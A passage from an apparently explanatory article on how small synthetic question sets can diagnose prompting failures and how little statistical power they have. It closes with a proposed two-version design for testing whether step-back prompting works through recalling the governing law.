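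If the answer key is wrong on a question, both prompts usually lose the same mark, which slightly shrinks the difference between them. Ambiguous questions are worse, because a prompt can change how the model interprets them. Khan's constrained prompt led GPT-5 to reject "at the same price" as unclear. In a set of 50 questions, a 5% error rate means two or three bad ones, close to half the smallest statistically significant lead.

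### What a small set is good for

Small synthetic sets are useful as diagnostic tools because a researcher can read every reply closely, which is impractical with 5,000 questions. With 50 items and three prompts, they can compare each step of all 150 replies with the known solution and see whether a model dropped a rule, followed a distractor or answered in a form that the scoring program could not parse.

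One clear case is also enough to show that a kind of failure exists, though not how often it happens. Controlled changes can show more, because accuracy that falls steadily over five chain lengths is better evidence of accumulating errors than one low score. Researchers can also use a set like this to check whether a prompt does what it is meant to do. Zhang and colleagues found that their strategy prompts changed the reasoning but not the accuracy, which they could not have learned from accuracy figures alone.

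A small benchmark can detect large effects. If two prompts give different results on a third of 50 independent items, the better one needs a lead of about ten questions, or 20 percentage points, to distinguish the difference from chance. Writing out the steps has gained that much over having to answer immediately in multi-step arithmetic. Step-back and chain-of-thought prompting have mostly differed by a few points, so a 50-item set cannot rank them, and a tie on it does not show that they are equal.

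A synthetic set could still test the idea behind step-back prompting. Each item would come in two versions, one that states the governing law and one that leaves it out. For the gas question, the first version would include PV = nRT. If step-back prompting works by getting the model to recall the law, it should beat chain-of-thought only when the law is missing. If its lead is the same in both versions, the lead must come from something else, such as the worked example or the prompt's opening sentence. In *RAISE*, the step-back prompts describe the model as an expert and the chain-of-thought prompt does not.

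The effective size of this test would depend on the number of templates, because extra versions of one template are easy to make but add little information. A positive result would apply to the tested model on problems built this way. Claims about accuracy on real exams would still have to be tested on real exam questions.
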